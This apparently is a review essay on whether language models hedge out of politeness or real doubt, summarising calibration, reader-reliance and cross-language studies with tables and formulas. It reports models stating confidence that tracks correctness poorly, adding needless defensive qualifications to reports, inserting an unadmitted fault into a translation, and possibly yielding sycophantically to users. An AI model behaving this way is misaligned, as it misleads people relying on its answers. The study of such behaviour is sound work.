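The task affects these values more than the choice of word does. On PopQA, "probably" and "possibly" differ by 0.16, but the value for "possibly" is 0.39 higher on SelfAware than on PopQA. Across all 11 datasets, "possibly" averages about 0.68, with a standard deviation of about 0.21. Its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) is about 0.32, twice the average of 0.16 for this model's markers. Someone who learned what "possibly" means in one task would misread it in another.

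Within a task, different markers tend to have similar values. On SelfAware, the six markers for which Liu and Cohan give figures all fall between 0.88 and 0.92, so a reader learns almost nothing about the model's confidence from which one it uses. The models' confidence in individual answers generally covered the whole range from 0 to 1, so there were differences that the markers could have expressed.

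If a model uses "probably" for surer answers than "possibly" in every task, readers can at least rely on the order. The order was fairly stable for most models, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.68 or higher for 11 of the 13 models, where 1 would mean an identical order. Without that marker, the correlation fell for 11 models, including from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash.

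This is limited evidence about everyday hedging, because the prompt instructed models to convey their uncertainty and to provide only a "hedged answer". Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in fizzy drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, although its internal confidence was 1.00. The model may have hedged only to follow the instructions, even though the result looks like excessive modesty.

### Stated numbers have the same problem

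Asking a model for a number avoids the ambiguity of words, but the way one asks still affects the answer. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) gave five small Qwen2.5 models factual and mathematical questions and elicited their confidence in three ways. The models gave a score from 0 to 100, picked one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or chose whether to answer or pass. In the last format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored nothing.

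If the three formats measured the same thing, they would rank the questions similarly. The researchers set a minimum correlation of 0.60 in advance. The correlations were 0.13 between scores and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between scores and passing.

In the third format, answering is worthwhile only if the expected score, $p - 2(1-p)$, is above zero, so the chance $p$ of being right must be greater than two-thirds. A model that really was 90% sure should therefore never pass. About 87% of the confidence scores were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 26.8% of those same questions.

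Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its sampled answers will disagree. The pooled correlation between the two was 0.086, close to zero. Agreement among sampled answers was about twice as good as stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The exact figure may not apply to today's assistants, because the models tested are no longer current and have at most 7 billion parameters. The researchers also asked for confidence ratings instead of counting hedges.

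A narrower study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), had six frontier models judge an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of the six, stated confidence either didn't predict whether the judgment was correct or tended to be higher when the judgment was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high number was better evidence of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was correct.

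### What weak tracking means for politeness

If models hedged out of a learned manner of speaking, one might expect each model to express its own fixed level of confidence whatever its answer, just as a person raised to say "I think" before every opinion would. But other explanations also fit these results, and some fit better.

Courtesy should mainly add hedges to answers the model is sure of, while a penalty on hedges during preference training should mainly remove them from answers it is unsure of. In plain question answering, missing hedges are much more common than unneeded ones. Yona and colleagues found no hedges at all under a plain request, and in Sadi and colleagues' data most of the lost information came from unflagged errors. Rater bias, which is directly visible in the reward models, is therefore a more likely cause of the missing hedges than courtesy.

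Poor self-knowledge could also explain why hedges track uncertainty weakly, since a model can't report a doubt it can't detect. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because a short instruction made hedges much more informative in several of the models that Tao and colleagues tested. The small Qwen2.5 models may be different. Disagreement among ten sampled answers showed uncertainty that their ratings didn't reflect, but a model writing a single answer doesn't have the other samples to compare. Their ratings also depended so much on the format that any effect of politeness or modesty would be hard to detect.

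None of these studies changed the social setting while holding the model's internal confidence fixed, so they can't rule out courtesy as a cause of hedging. Factual quizzes also give a model little reason to be tactful.

### Do any 2026 models hedge too much?

If politeness lowers stated confidence, some models should be underconfident, and a few results from 2026 point that way. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found them overconfident on average but underconfident on the easiest tasks. This pattern can arise without modesty if a model doesn't adjust its stated confidence enough to difficulty. For example, a model that always states 80% will be underconfident on a task where it is right 95% of the time and overconfident on one where it is right 60% of the time.

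Claude Opus 4.6 is a stronger case. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 private multiple-choice questions and give the probability that each answer was correct. The questions covered spatial reasoning, mathematics, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Opus 4.6 stated less confidence than its accuracy justified in all four categories.

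It also tied for the best Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It scored 0.103, compared with 0.1875 for guessing at 25% confidence. Its stated confidence clearly separated right answers from wrong ones, so its modesty, if it is modesty, lowered its confidence without making it uninformative. A reader could correct for most of the understatement. Clues in the answer options may also explain the underconfidence on the unknowable questions. Several strong models stated 25% there, which is correct for a pure guess among four options, but they were right more often than that.

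ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared these probabilities, which Opus 4.6 gave on request, with accuracy rather than internal confidence. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) gives one example that compares hedges with repeated answers. Asked how to make oneself sneeze, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered correctly and consistently in every sample but still wrote "I think" and "not completely confident". The researchers chose this example to illustrate a failure of their method, so it shows that unnecessary hedging happens but not how often.

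Ghosh and colleagues' count of excessive hedging is unreliable. Among 831 questions, they found 90 where the model's stated confidence was low but its answers agreed, and only 9 where its stated confidence was high but its answers disagreed. They drew the line between low and high at 0.5, and after calibration stated confidence almost never rose above it, so nearly every mismatch had to look like excessive hedging. All 90 cases also came from two of the combinations of model and task. When the researchers measured the size of the mismatch directly, it averaged −0.006, so the models showed no overall tendency to understate their confidence.

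Longer writing gives better evidence of needless caution. For *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, Chang (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol expand 25 short project drafts into reports of about 500 words. One draft set a target of cutting processing time from 14 days to five. The model added that delivering the technology alone would not show that the project had met its objectives, though the draft had not suggested it would. A second AI model counted 59 instances of such caution across the 25 reports. Its criteria included denying claims the draft never made, inventing doubts, and weakening a supported claim with words like "may".

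Because the draft supplied the facts, most of these qualifications can't express doubt about a half-remembered answer. They look more like the hedges people use to avoid blame and protect their reputation. Chang suggests that the model writes as if for a hostile reviewer, and cites an experiment by Liao and colleagues. In that experiment, GPT models added qualifications when asked to check their claims, and added even more when asked to address reviewers' concerns. The task was to write a "rigorous" report for a supervisor, which may also have encouraged caution, and Chang didn't try a different reader. The study is small, and no human checked the AI assessor's counts.

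Telling the model to avoid defensive writing cut these added qualifications from 59 to 7, but the unsupported facts the assessor found in the reports rose from 2 to 51. Telling it instead that it needn't consider doubts or claims absent from the draft cut the qualifications to one, and the reports kept 487 of the drafts' 509 claims, up from 409.

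## Do models hedge more in some languages, and do readers allow for it?

A model's polite hedge does harm if readers mistake it for doubt, or if they learn from such hedges to ignore all hedges. The American readers in the trivia experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2024) treated hedges as signs of doubt. They looked up most of the hedged answers and relied on most of the others, including plain statements.

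Zhou and colleagues then ran three longer versions to see how readers respond when a model's markers mislead them. Each had 25 new participants, who played 50 rounds with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin and got feedback after every round. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so someone who always relied on them would score zero.

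In the calibrated version, Marvin used strengtheners only for right answers and weakeners only for wrong ones. In the first 20 rounds, Marvin used a strengthener for five wrong answers in the overconfident version and a weakener for five right answers in the underconfident version. The markers were reliable in the last 30 rounds of every version.

| Version | Good decisions in the misleading rounds | Good decisions in the later rounds |
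|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

Players in the calibrated version made good decisions 97% of the time. Unneeded hedges harmed players' decisions more than false confidence did at first, but players fully recovered. Players who had seen false confidence did not fully recover, even though the markers had been reliable for 30 rounds. They also began to rely on hedged answers slightly more often (9% of the time, against 3% in a comparison group), although every hedged answer was wrong.

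A polite hedge on a right answer is an underconfident error, so this result is fairly reassuring about polite hedging. But the players recovered because Marvin stopped making the error and because they learned the right answer each time. A model that habitually hedges to be polite wouldn't stop, and people who look something up for work rarely learn the right answer so quickly. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, which may have removed some people who ignored the markers.

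### Hedges that don't track errors

Polite hedges can appear on both right and wrong answers, as did the hedges that Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and showed most of them answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The answers actually came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong.

In two of the groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers opened with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". All participants could search the web.

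| Group | Agreed with the AI | Own answers right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the search engine and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. Since the hedges were random, people couldn't use them to identify wrong answers. The hedges helped because the search engine was so unreliable that almost any reason to check elsewhere was useful. If it had been right 95% of the time, the same hedges would mostly have wasted people's time.

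First-person hedges seem to have made people warier of the whole system. People who saw them agreed with hedged answers only slightly less often than with unhedged ones (73.4% against 79.5%, not a significant difference) and were less willing to use the system again. Impersonal hedges mainly lowered agreement with the hedged answers (70.9%, against 84.7% for unhedged ones) and did not make people less willing to use the system. This difference matters for politeness because many polite hedges, such as "I think" and "I could be wrong", are in the first person.

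Kim and colleagues also asked participants why the system expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 people who had seen hedges, 102 said it had trouble answering the question, for example because its sources conflicted. Only a few suspected social motives, such as wanting to seem human and thoughtful or to avoid liability. By contrast, most of the French adults who imagined a doctor saying "possibly" about deafness thought the doctor was being tactful. People may take machines more literally, but a speaker also has little reason to be tactful when answering a medical trivia question.

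### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, September 2026) compared hedges that appeared only on errors with hedges that a model's own uncertainty would produce. In the study, 210 UK adults read recorded exchanges from a puzzle game. A person who could see the target pattern had told GPT-4.1 which piece to place, and GPT-4.1 could see the pieces but not the pattern. Participants judged whether they would accept each move.

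GPT-4.1 picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. With its original messages, participants accepted 79% of right moves and 78% of wrong ones, so the messages did not help them spot errors. When given a precise description of the chosen piece, participants accepted 57% of wrong moves.

For another group, the researchers used the right answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For a further group, they hedged moves wherever GPT-4.1 had spread its stated probabilities widely over the pieces. The table compares acceptance of the hedged moves with acceptance of the same moves with only a description.

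| Who was hedging | Wrong moves | Right moves |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, who knew the answers | 59% → 34% | none hedged |
| GPT-4.1's own uncertainty | 57% → 41% | 87% → 49% |

The well-placed hedges helped people reject wrong moves without making them reject right ones, and participants who saw these hedges judged moves about as well as those who could see the board. Of the hedges based on GPT-4.1's uncertainty, 69% fell on wrong moves, barely better than chance because about 64% of all moves were wrong. Their effect on judgments of wrong moves was not statistically significant. The large drop for right moves comes from only 13 moves, so its size is uncertain.

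The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong moves shows how well people could tell them apart. It was 37 points with well-placed hedges, 10 points with hedges based on the model's uncertainty, and 21.5 points with descriptions alone. The last two gaps don't differ significantly, so Poelitz and colleagues haven't shown that badly placed hedges are worse than none, but they have shown that readers respond to hedges whether or not they are well placed. Courteous hedges that fall mainly on right moves would be worse placed than the hedges based on the model's uncertainty.

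### The same questions in five languages

Those readers were American or British. Readers may take hedges less literally in a language such as Japanese, where, according to linguists, people often hedge without being in doubt. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) examined which markers models produce in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and how bilingual readers respond to them.

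They used the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, in all five languages. The Japanese version was a machine translation checked by people, and the French, German and Mandarin versions came from Google Translate. The models were GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2024.

Each prompt contained ten worked examples, five with an expression of certainty and five with an expression of uncertainty. Recruited speakers of each language had supplied the expressions. The researchers used the same three sets of example questions in every language, which produced 22,482 answers per model in each language.

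For each language, three people with advanced proficiency then rated GPT-4o's expressions from 1 to 7. Ratings of 1 or 2 counted as weak, 3 to 5 as moderate, and 6 or 7 as strong. For the Llama models, the researchers trained classifiers to imitate these raters.

GPT-4o's markers differed a lot between languages, roughly as linguists would predict. Weakeners made up 59% of its markers in Japanese, compared with about 4% in English and 9% in French. Strengtheners made up 80% in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English.

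GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions was nearly the same in Japanese (77%) and Mandarin (76%), so the Japanese questions probably weren't harder. This makes the study some of the better evidence that convention affects stated confidence. But the researchers didn't measure internal confidence, and a model can be equally accurate in two languages but less sure in one.

### How much of the difference is real?

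GPT-4o often failed to follow the format and produce a marker, and the researchers excluded those answers. It succeeded in 77% of Japanese runs but only 29% of English runs and 23% of Mandarin runs. Counting the failures changes some of the comparisons.

| Language | Runs with a usable marker | Main finding among usable runs | Same finding as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 77% | 59% weakeners | 45% |
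| English | 29% | 4% weakeners | 1% |
| English | 29% | 42% strengtheners | 12% |
| German | 55% | 53% strengtheners | 29% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 80% strengtheners | 19% |

The difference between Japanese and English weakeners remains clear. But German now has more strengtheners than Mandarin, and Mandarin's lead over English shrinks from 38 points to about 6. The researchers collected the Mandarin answers in February 2025, about five months after the others, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

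A less obvious problem is how raters classified the phrases. GPT-4o's most common Japanese weakeners included several forms of *to omou* ("I think"), which raters put in the weak category. The French *je pense que c'est* and the German *ich denke, dass es … ist*, which both mean "I think it is", went into the moderate category. The raters may have been right if *to omou* sounds weaker to Japanese speakers. But agreement among raters was only fair to moderate, and moving *to omou* to the moderate category would shrink the 59% considerably.

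The prompts also supplied some of the hedging. They contained equal numbers of certain and uncertain examples, but the phrases came from local speakers, whose confident phrases may have been milder in some languages than in others. If so, a model that merely copied the examples would appear to follow national norms. The tiny Japanese models that Chen and colleagues tested without such examples hardly hedged.

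### What bilingual readers did

For the reader study, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people fluent in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weakeners in it. Participants saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages, each with only the beginning of an AI's reply, and decided whether to use the reply or look the answer up. Testing the same people in both languages removes many of the differences that separate national samples would have.

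French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones. People relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English, including when it hedged. Rathi and colleagues conclude that readers discount Japanese hedges because hedging is normal in Japanese.

However, participants also relied more on replies with moderate and strong markers in Japanese. If they were only discounting polite hedges, their response to "I'm certain" shouldn't have changed much. They may have been more willing to rely on the AI in Japanese for another reason, such as feeling more at ease in the language. A larger increase for hedges than for strengtheners would support the politeness explanation, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

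The choice of phrases could also explain part of the result. GPT-4o's most common English weakeners were expressions like "It could be" and "It might be", while most of the Japanese ones meant "I think it's". If the reader study used these common phrases, people may have relied more on the Japanese replies because "I think" is a milder hedge than "it might be". A new study could separate this from culture by asking the same readers what probability each phrase conveys and comparing how much they rely on phrases with equal ratings.

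### The risk of relying on a confident error

Rathi and colleagues combine the two halves of their study in one number. They multiply the chance that a reader relies on an answer with a strengthener by the chance that such an answer is wrong:

$$\text{overreliance risk} = P(\text{rely} \mid \text{strong}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{strong})$$

| Language | Readers rely on strengtheners | GPT-4o wrong after a strengthener | Overreliance risk |
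|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.34% | 11.26% | 7.47% |
| French | 54.54% | 15.97% | 8.71% |
| German | 61.90% | 15.42% | 9.55% |
| Japanese | 78.91% | 14.85% | 11.72% |

The Japanese risk is nearly 1.6 times the English one. It would still have been 9.9% if readers had relied on Japanese strengtheners at the English rate, so GPT-4o's higher error rate in Japanese explains more than half of the difference. The English reliance figure averages all three bilingual groups, so the comparison is partly between different people.

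This number covers only answers that have a strengthener and ignores how often each marker appears, so it does not show that more hedging in Japanese fails to lower the overall risk, as Rathi and colleagues suggest. In English, 42% of markers were strengtheners, so about 3.1% of marked answers would be confident, wrong and relied on. The Japanese figure would be lower if strengtheners made up less than about 27% of markers. Weakeners made up 59% of Japanese markers, so strengtheners can't exceed 41%, but their exact share isn't in the paper's text.

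A full calculation would cover every kind of marker $m$, including weakeners and plain statements:

$$P(\text{rely and wrong}) = \sum_m P(m)\,P(\text{wrong} \mid m)\,P(\text{rely} \mid m)$$

Hedged answers matter most for the question about politeness. If Japanese readers rely on hedged answers more often, and GPT-4o hedges most of its Japanese answers, they could accept more errors after a hedge than after a strengthener.

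The risks were much higher for Llama 3.1, reaching 54.95% for the smaller model in Japanese, but its wording has little to do with this. That model got 69% of the Japanese questions wrong overall and 70% wrong when it used a strengthener. In German, both figures were 77%. Its strengtheners gave almost no information about whether an answer was right, so its "overconfidence rate" is simply its error rate, and most of the extra risk outside English comes from lower accuracy in those languages.

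### Can readers just allow for the convention?

A polite convention need not mislead people who know it. If a Japanese speaker adds *to omou* ("I think") to nearly every statement, listeners who know this can take those statements as close to unhedged. A model that follows the convention would then be easier to understand than one that used *to omou* only for serious doubt. Forcing it to hedge only as often as English speakers do could make it sound brusque or overconfident.

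Readers who allow for polite hedges may also ignore real warnings. In an invented example, two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The first hedges sparingly, on 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 4 of its 80 right ones. The second also hedges out of courtesy, on 16 of its wrong answers and 44 of its right ones.

| Model | Hedged answers | Share of hedged answers that are wrong | Errors accepted if the reader checks every hedge | Errors accepted if the reader ignores hedges |
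|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing | 16 | 75% | 8 | 20 |
| Courteous | 60 | 27% | 4 | 20 |

Readers may understandably ignore the courteous model's hedges, since checking them takes 60 searches to catch 16 errors. But if they also ignore the sparing model's hedges, they accept 12 errors that 16 searches would have caught. Readers learn this habit from other people and other models, so it can be wrong for the model they are using.

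Readers may not have lost much by discounting hedges from the models in this study. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used strengtheners than when it used other markers, and the Llama models were about equally accurate with every kind of marker. Readers who have learned to skip hedges would lose more with a newer model whose hedges track its errors well.

Readers might also ignore only the routine hedges and still notice rarer ones, such as an explicit "I'm not sure". Rathi and colleagues grouped all weak markers together, so their results can't show whether readers do this. If they do, a model could keep *to omou* as a courtesy and use a more explicit phrase for doubt.

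### Newer models and other languages

No one appears to have directly replicated the five-language study with a 2026 model. The low success rates for GPT-4o also make it hard to guess what newer assistants would do unprompted. A good replication would use questions written in each language, let the models answer in their own words, and sample several answers to each question to estimate internal confidence.

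*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on short stories in which the right response was to express either certainty or uncertainty. The model got over 90% of the certain cases right in both Chinese and Italian, but 44% of the uncertain cases in Chinese and 64% in Italian. It was therefore overconfident in both languages, as it was in English.

The same study found patterns in the model's internal activity that marked uncertainty across languages. The researchers interpret them as an abstract signal of uncertainty that arises before the model chooses words in a particular language. *Shared Doubt* (2026) also found evidence of a shared signal. A probe trained on a model's internal states in one language could predict the model's confidence in languages left out of the probe's training. If models have a shared signal of doubt, differences in hedging between languages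 could come from how they put that doubt into words, and politeness would affect that step.

But confidence can also vary between languages for reasons unrelated to politeness or modesty. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models were less well calibrated outside English, especially in languages that have little training data or differ greatly from English. The models may be less well calibrated in those languages simply because they know them less well.

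A model can also be too cautious outside English. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged how hard texts from a children's encyclopedia were to read. It was more accurate on French texts than on English ones (94.7% against 88.7%) but less confident, averaging 7.6 against 8.0 on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers attribute the lower confidence to the smaller amount of French training data. French speakers aren't known for hedging much more than English speakers, so modesty is an unlikely explanation.

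English-centred training could have the opposite effect, making models sound more like confident English speakers in every language. Rathi and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, offer a small piece of evidence from translation. They had GPT-4.5 translate five emails into Japanese, each from an American employee to a supervisor. When prompted only to translate, the model made modest changes, such as adding an honorific to the supervisor's first name. It adapted the emails much more when the prompt described Japanese business etiquette.

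Some of the added courtesy changed the email's meaning. One employee had asked for more time because a colleague's dashboard was out of date. When given the etiquette instructions, GPT-4.5 added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly" to its translation, although the employee had not admitted to this. A Japanese supervisor may recognize the phrase as a polite formula, but someone reading it translated literally back into English would probably take it as an admission of fault.

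Readers can also misread hedges that come from another language. Tenzer and colleagues give the example of a Japanese employee who is asked whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. and answers "It is possible" to signal hesitation. They also cite research in which American workers misread a Japanese "maybe" as agreement. The bilingual readers in the five-language study could see which language they were reading and adjust for it, but someone who sees only the English translation of a Japanese answer lacks that cue.

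## Does stated confidence change with the listener or the gravity of the news?

A model may know less in one language than in another, so a difference in its stated confidence between languages may not be due to politeness alone. A cleaner test keeps the question and the language the same and changes only who is asking or how much is at stake. If a model hedges to be polite, its stated confidence should change even though its knowledge hasn't.

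### Answering a boss or a monarch

Ulmer and colleagues tested this with 250 trivia questions and six commercial models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command R+, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Medium. They had each model answer in eight roles, such as an employee talking to a boss, a citizen at an audience with a monarch, or a parent talking to a child. In a ninth, neutral setting, the model just answered trivia questions. The prompt told the model to express its confidence as a percentage, in words or not at all, whichever was natural.

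In the neutral setting, most models either gave no sign of their confidence or used only one form, words or a percentage. Under a strict hierarchy, as with the monarch, they almost always expressed their confidence, often using both words and a percentage even though the instructions in the prompt were to pick one option.

The setting clearly affected what the models wrote, but deference may not be the reason. The researchers counted whether an answer expressed any level of confidence, so "I'm 100% certain, Your Majesty" would count as much as "perhaps, Your Majesty". The prompts also differed in motive. The employee wanted to impress the boss by being thorough and the citizen wanted to make a good impression, while the neutral prompt asked only for accuracy. A model might add a percentage because it sounds thorough. It might also imitate how courtiers talk in stories, which wouldn't show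 that it defers to its own users.

Ulmer and colleagues also checked whether the expressions were any guide to correctness. For percentages, the expected calibration error varied widely between settings, although the questions were identical, and some errors were as high as 44%. For words, they used Yule's Y, a measure of association between two yes-or-no properties. Here the properties are whether the marker is a strengthener or a weakener, and whether the answer is correct. In its standard form,

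$$Y = \frac{\sqrt{ad} - \sqrt{bc}}{\sqrt{ad} + \sqrt{bc}}$$

where $a$ is the number of correct answers with a strengthener, $b$ the number of wrong answers with a strengthener, $c$ the number of correct answers with a weakener, and $d$ the number of wrong answers with a weakener. Y is 1 if the model uses strengtheners only for correct answers and weakeners only for wrong ones. It is 0 if the markers carry no information about correctness, and −1 if the model uses them exactly backwards.

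Suppose a model uses a marker in 77 answers to a friend:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthener | 36 | 9 |
| Weakener | 16 | 16 |

Then $\sqrt{36 \times 16} = 24$ and $\sqrt{9 \times 16} = 12$, so Y = 12/36, or 0.33. Now suppose the model gives a monarch the same answers but, out of deference, replaces the strengthener with a weakener in 20 of the correct ones. The top row becomes 16 and 9, the bottom row becomes 36 and 16, and Y falls to −0.06. The answers are as accurate as before, but the markers no longer help the monarch decide which ones to trust.

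In the experiments, Y ranged from perfect to backwards use of markers, but a few answers can produce an extreme value. A model that used only two weakeners, both on wrong answers, would score a perfect 1 even if it had put strengtheners on dozens of other wrong answers. Y also ignores plain statements, which readers tend to take as confident.

### Playing an expert or a layperson

Changing the speaker has a more consistent effect. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology questions from high school to PhD level. They showed a model ten questions at a time and asked how many it could answer correctly, then separately had it answer them. They repeated this after telling the model to act as an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person.

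To compare a persona with the model's ordinary self, they calculated

$$\text{overplacement} = (C_{\text{persona}} - A_{\text{persona}}) - (C_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{self}})$$

where $C$ is the predicted score and $A$ the actual score. In an invented example, a model speaking as itself predicts 7 out of 10 and gets 6. As an expert it predicts 9 and still gets 6, so its overplacement is 3 − 1 = 2. As a layperson it predicts 3 and gets 6, which gives −3 − 1 = −4.

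All three models overestimated their scores when they played experts and underestimated them when they played laypeople, though their accuracy changed little. Llama 3 and Claude 3 also underestimated their scores when they played people of any race, gender or age. Their estimates were lower as women than as men, and lower as adults under 25 or over 54 than as those in between. GPT-4o's estimates were nearly even. The paper contradicts itself about whether Asian personas raised or lowered confidence, so it supports no conclusion about them.

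These results seem to reflect stereotypes about what people know more than manners. A real layperson would get fewer chemistry questions right, so a low prediction fits the character, but it is wrong here because a model playing a layperson still answers with everything it has learned. The experiment also changed the speaker and not the listener, while deference depends on the listener. Still, the results show that a developer who tells an assistant it is a world-class expert risks raising its stated confidence without making it more accurate.

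### Hedged praise

Hedges are easier to interpret when the speaker has nothing to be unsure about. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) used scenes from *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, in which one character gives another feedback on, for example, a presentation. Each scene specifies the speaker's real opinion, from zero to three hearts, and whether the speaker wants to be informative, to be kind, to do both, or has no particular goal.

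In the first experiment, models chose from eight phrases that combined "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". Larger models chose much as people had. GPT-4o's choices correlated with people's at 0.75, although the correlation was only 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and close to zero for the smallest models. When the goal was to be both kind and informative, people and the better models said that a bad performance "wasn't terrible". When the goal was only to be informative, people often said it "was bad", but models sometimes still chose a softer phrase.

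Zhao and Hawkins tested some base models, which did nearly as well as their instruction-tuned versions. The correlation was 0.65 for the base version of Qwen2.5-72B and 0.66 for the tuned version. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 0.66 for the base version and 0.73 for the tuned version. Pretraining alone therefore seems to teach a large model much about when people soften a judgment. This supports the first half of the politeness hypothesis better than counts of hedges in trivia answers do.

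In the second experiment, 156 people and three models wrote the feedback in their own words. Two other models then sorted the replies using Brown and Levinson's categories, and the researchers corrected the results. As the speaker's opinion improved, both people and models used more friendly strategies such as compliments. People also dropped most of their negative politeness, the category that includes hedges, because praise doesn't threaten anyone's face. Models kept using it, even when the speaker's opinion was a three-heart rating and the only goal was to be informative.

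A model that hedges that praise can't be expressing doubt about the speaker's opinion, because the scene specifies the opinion. This is some of the clearest evidence that models hedge for reasons other than doubt. The evidence is limited because negative politeness includes apologies and indirect questions as well as hedges, and because the overall difference between people's and models' strategies was small.

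Zhao and Hawkins worry that readers will mistake such hedges for criticism. "Your analysis seems reasonably sound" could express a model's full approval or hint at a flaw. They didn't test whether readers make this mistake. Another 156 people compared the models' replies with human ones and preferred the models' 66% of the time. But these judges were onlookers who could see the speaker's real rating, whereas the person receiving the feedback usually has to guess whether a hedge hides criticism.

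The replies the judges preferred did not differ significantly from the others in their mix of politeness strategies, so the preference doesn't show that the judges liked the hedges. But if raters don't penalize hedged praise, preference training won't push a model to drop it, even while it removes hedges from factual answers.

### Choosing words for cancer and for restaurants

People interpret "possibly" as a higher probability when it describes the risk of deafness than when it describes the risk of insomnia, because more of them suspect that the speaker is being tactful. A model that had learned this kind of tact might choose milder words for more serious outcomes. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how nine models put probabilities into words in six settings. Three were high-stakes (cancer, floods and severe drug allergies), one was medium-stakes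 (gambling), and two were low-stakes (restaurant recommendations and sightings of the northern lights).

The researchers gave the models lists of 100 simulated risk estimates and had them choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They scored whether higher probabilities got stronger phrases. The setting affected most models' scores, but the researchers found no consistent effect of the stakes. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, and the setting barely affected it.

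This score could easily miss tact, because it depends on the order of the phrases, not their strength. Suppose a model calls a 70% chance of seeing the northern lights "likely" but a 70% chance of cancer "about as likely as not", and also lowers every other phrase about cancer by one step. Its phrases are still in the right order within each setting, so the two settings could get equal scores. A direct test would compare the phrases a model chooses for the same probability in different settings.

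Other results give some evidence against tact. GPT-5.4 matched each probability level with a single phrase, which leaves little room for softening bad news. Compared with the ranges experts use, the phrases all nine models chose tended to overstate how likely the events were, whereas a tactful speaker would understate the chance of cancer. But that tendency is an average across all outcomes, including pleasant ones. The models also had no patient to address, even in the cancer setting, where the prompt cast the model as a doctor deciding whether to start chemotherapy and had it reply with only the chosen phrases.

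The models were much worse at a second task, describing how uncertain each prediction was. They mostly used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", however widely the estimates were spread. Giving them the exact figures didn't help, so they seem to have had trouble choosing words rather than working out the statistics. They may use noncommittal language out of habit, but they weren't responding to grave news.

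Cerda-Mardini and colleagues studied how models choose probability words, not how they interpret them. To test interpretation, one could easily give a model the story about the family doctor and ask what probability the doctor had in mind for deafness and for insomnia. The study cites work by Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. If that finding holds, grave news may lead a model to withhold information rather than soften it.

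### Three reasons to give way

A user who disagrees with a model puts more pressure on it than one who asks a question. If the model then sounds less sure or changes its answer, politeness is one possible explanation, but there are at least two others.

| Explanation | What changes | What should increase the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | The wording, while the answer and internal confidence stay the same | The user's rank or feelings |
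| Sycophancy | The answer moves towards the user's view against the model's own judgment | Signs that the user wants agreement |
| Reasonable updating | Internal confidence changes, and the wording follows | The other person's reliability and the model's initial uncertainty |

Only the third is what we would want from a good adviser, and Bayes' rule gives a standard for it. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model believes B with probability $p$. An adviser who is right with probability $r$ says A. The model's confidence in B should become

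$$P(B \mid \text{adviser says A}) = \frac{(1-r)\,p}{(1-r)\,p + r\,(1-p)}$$

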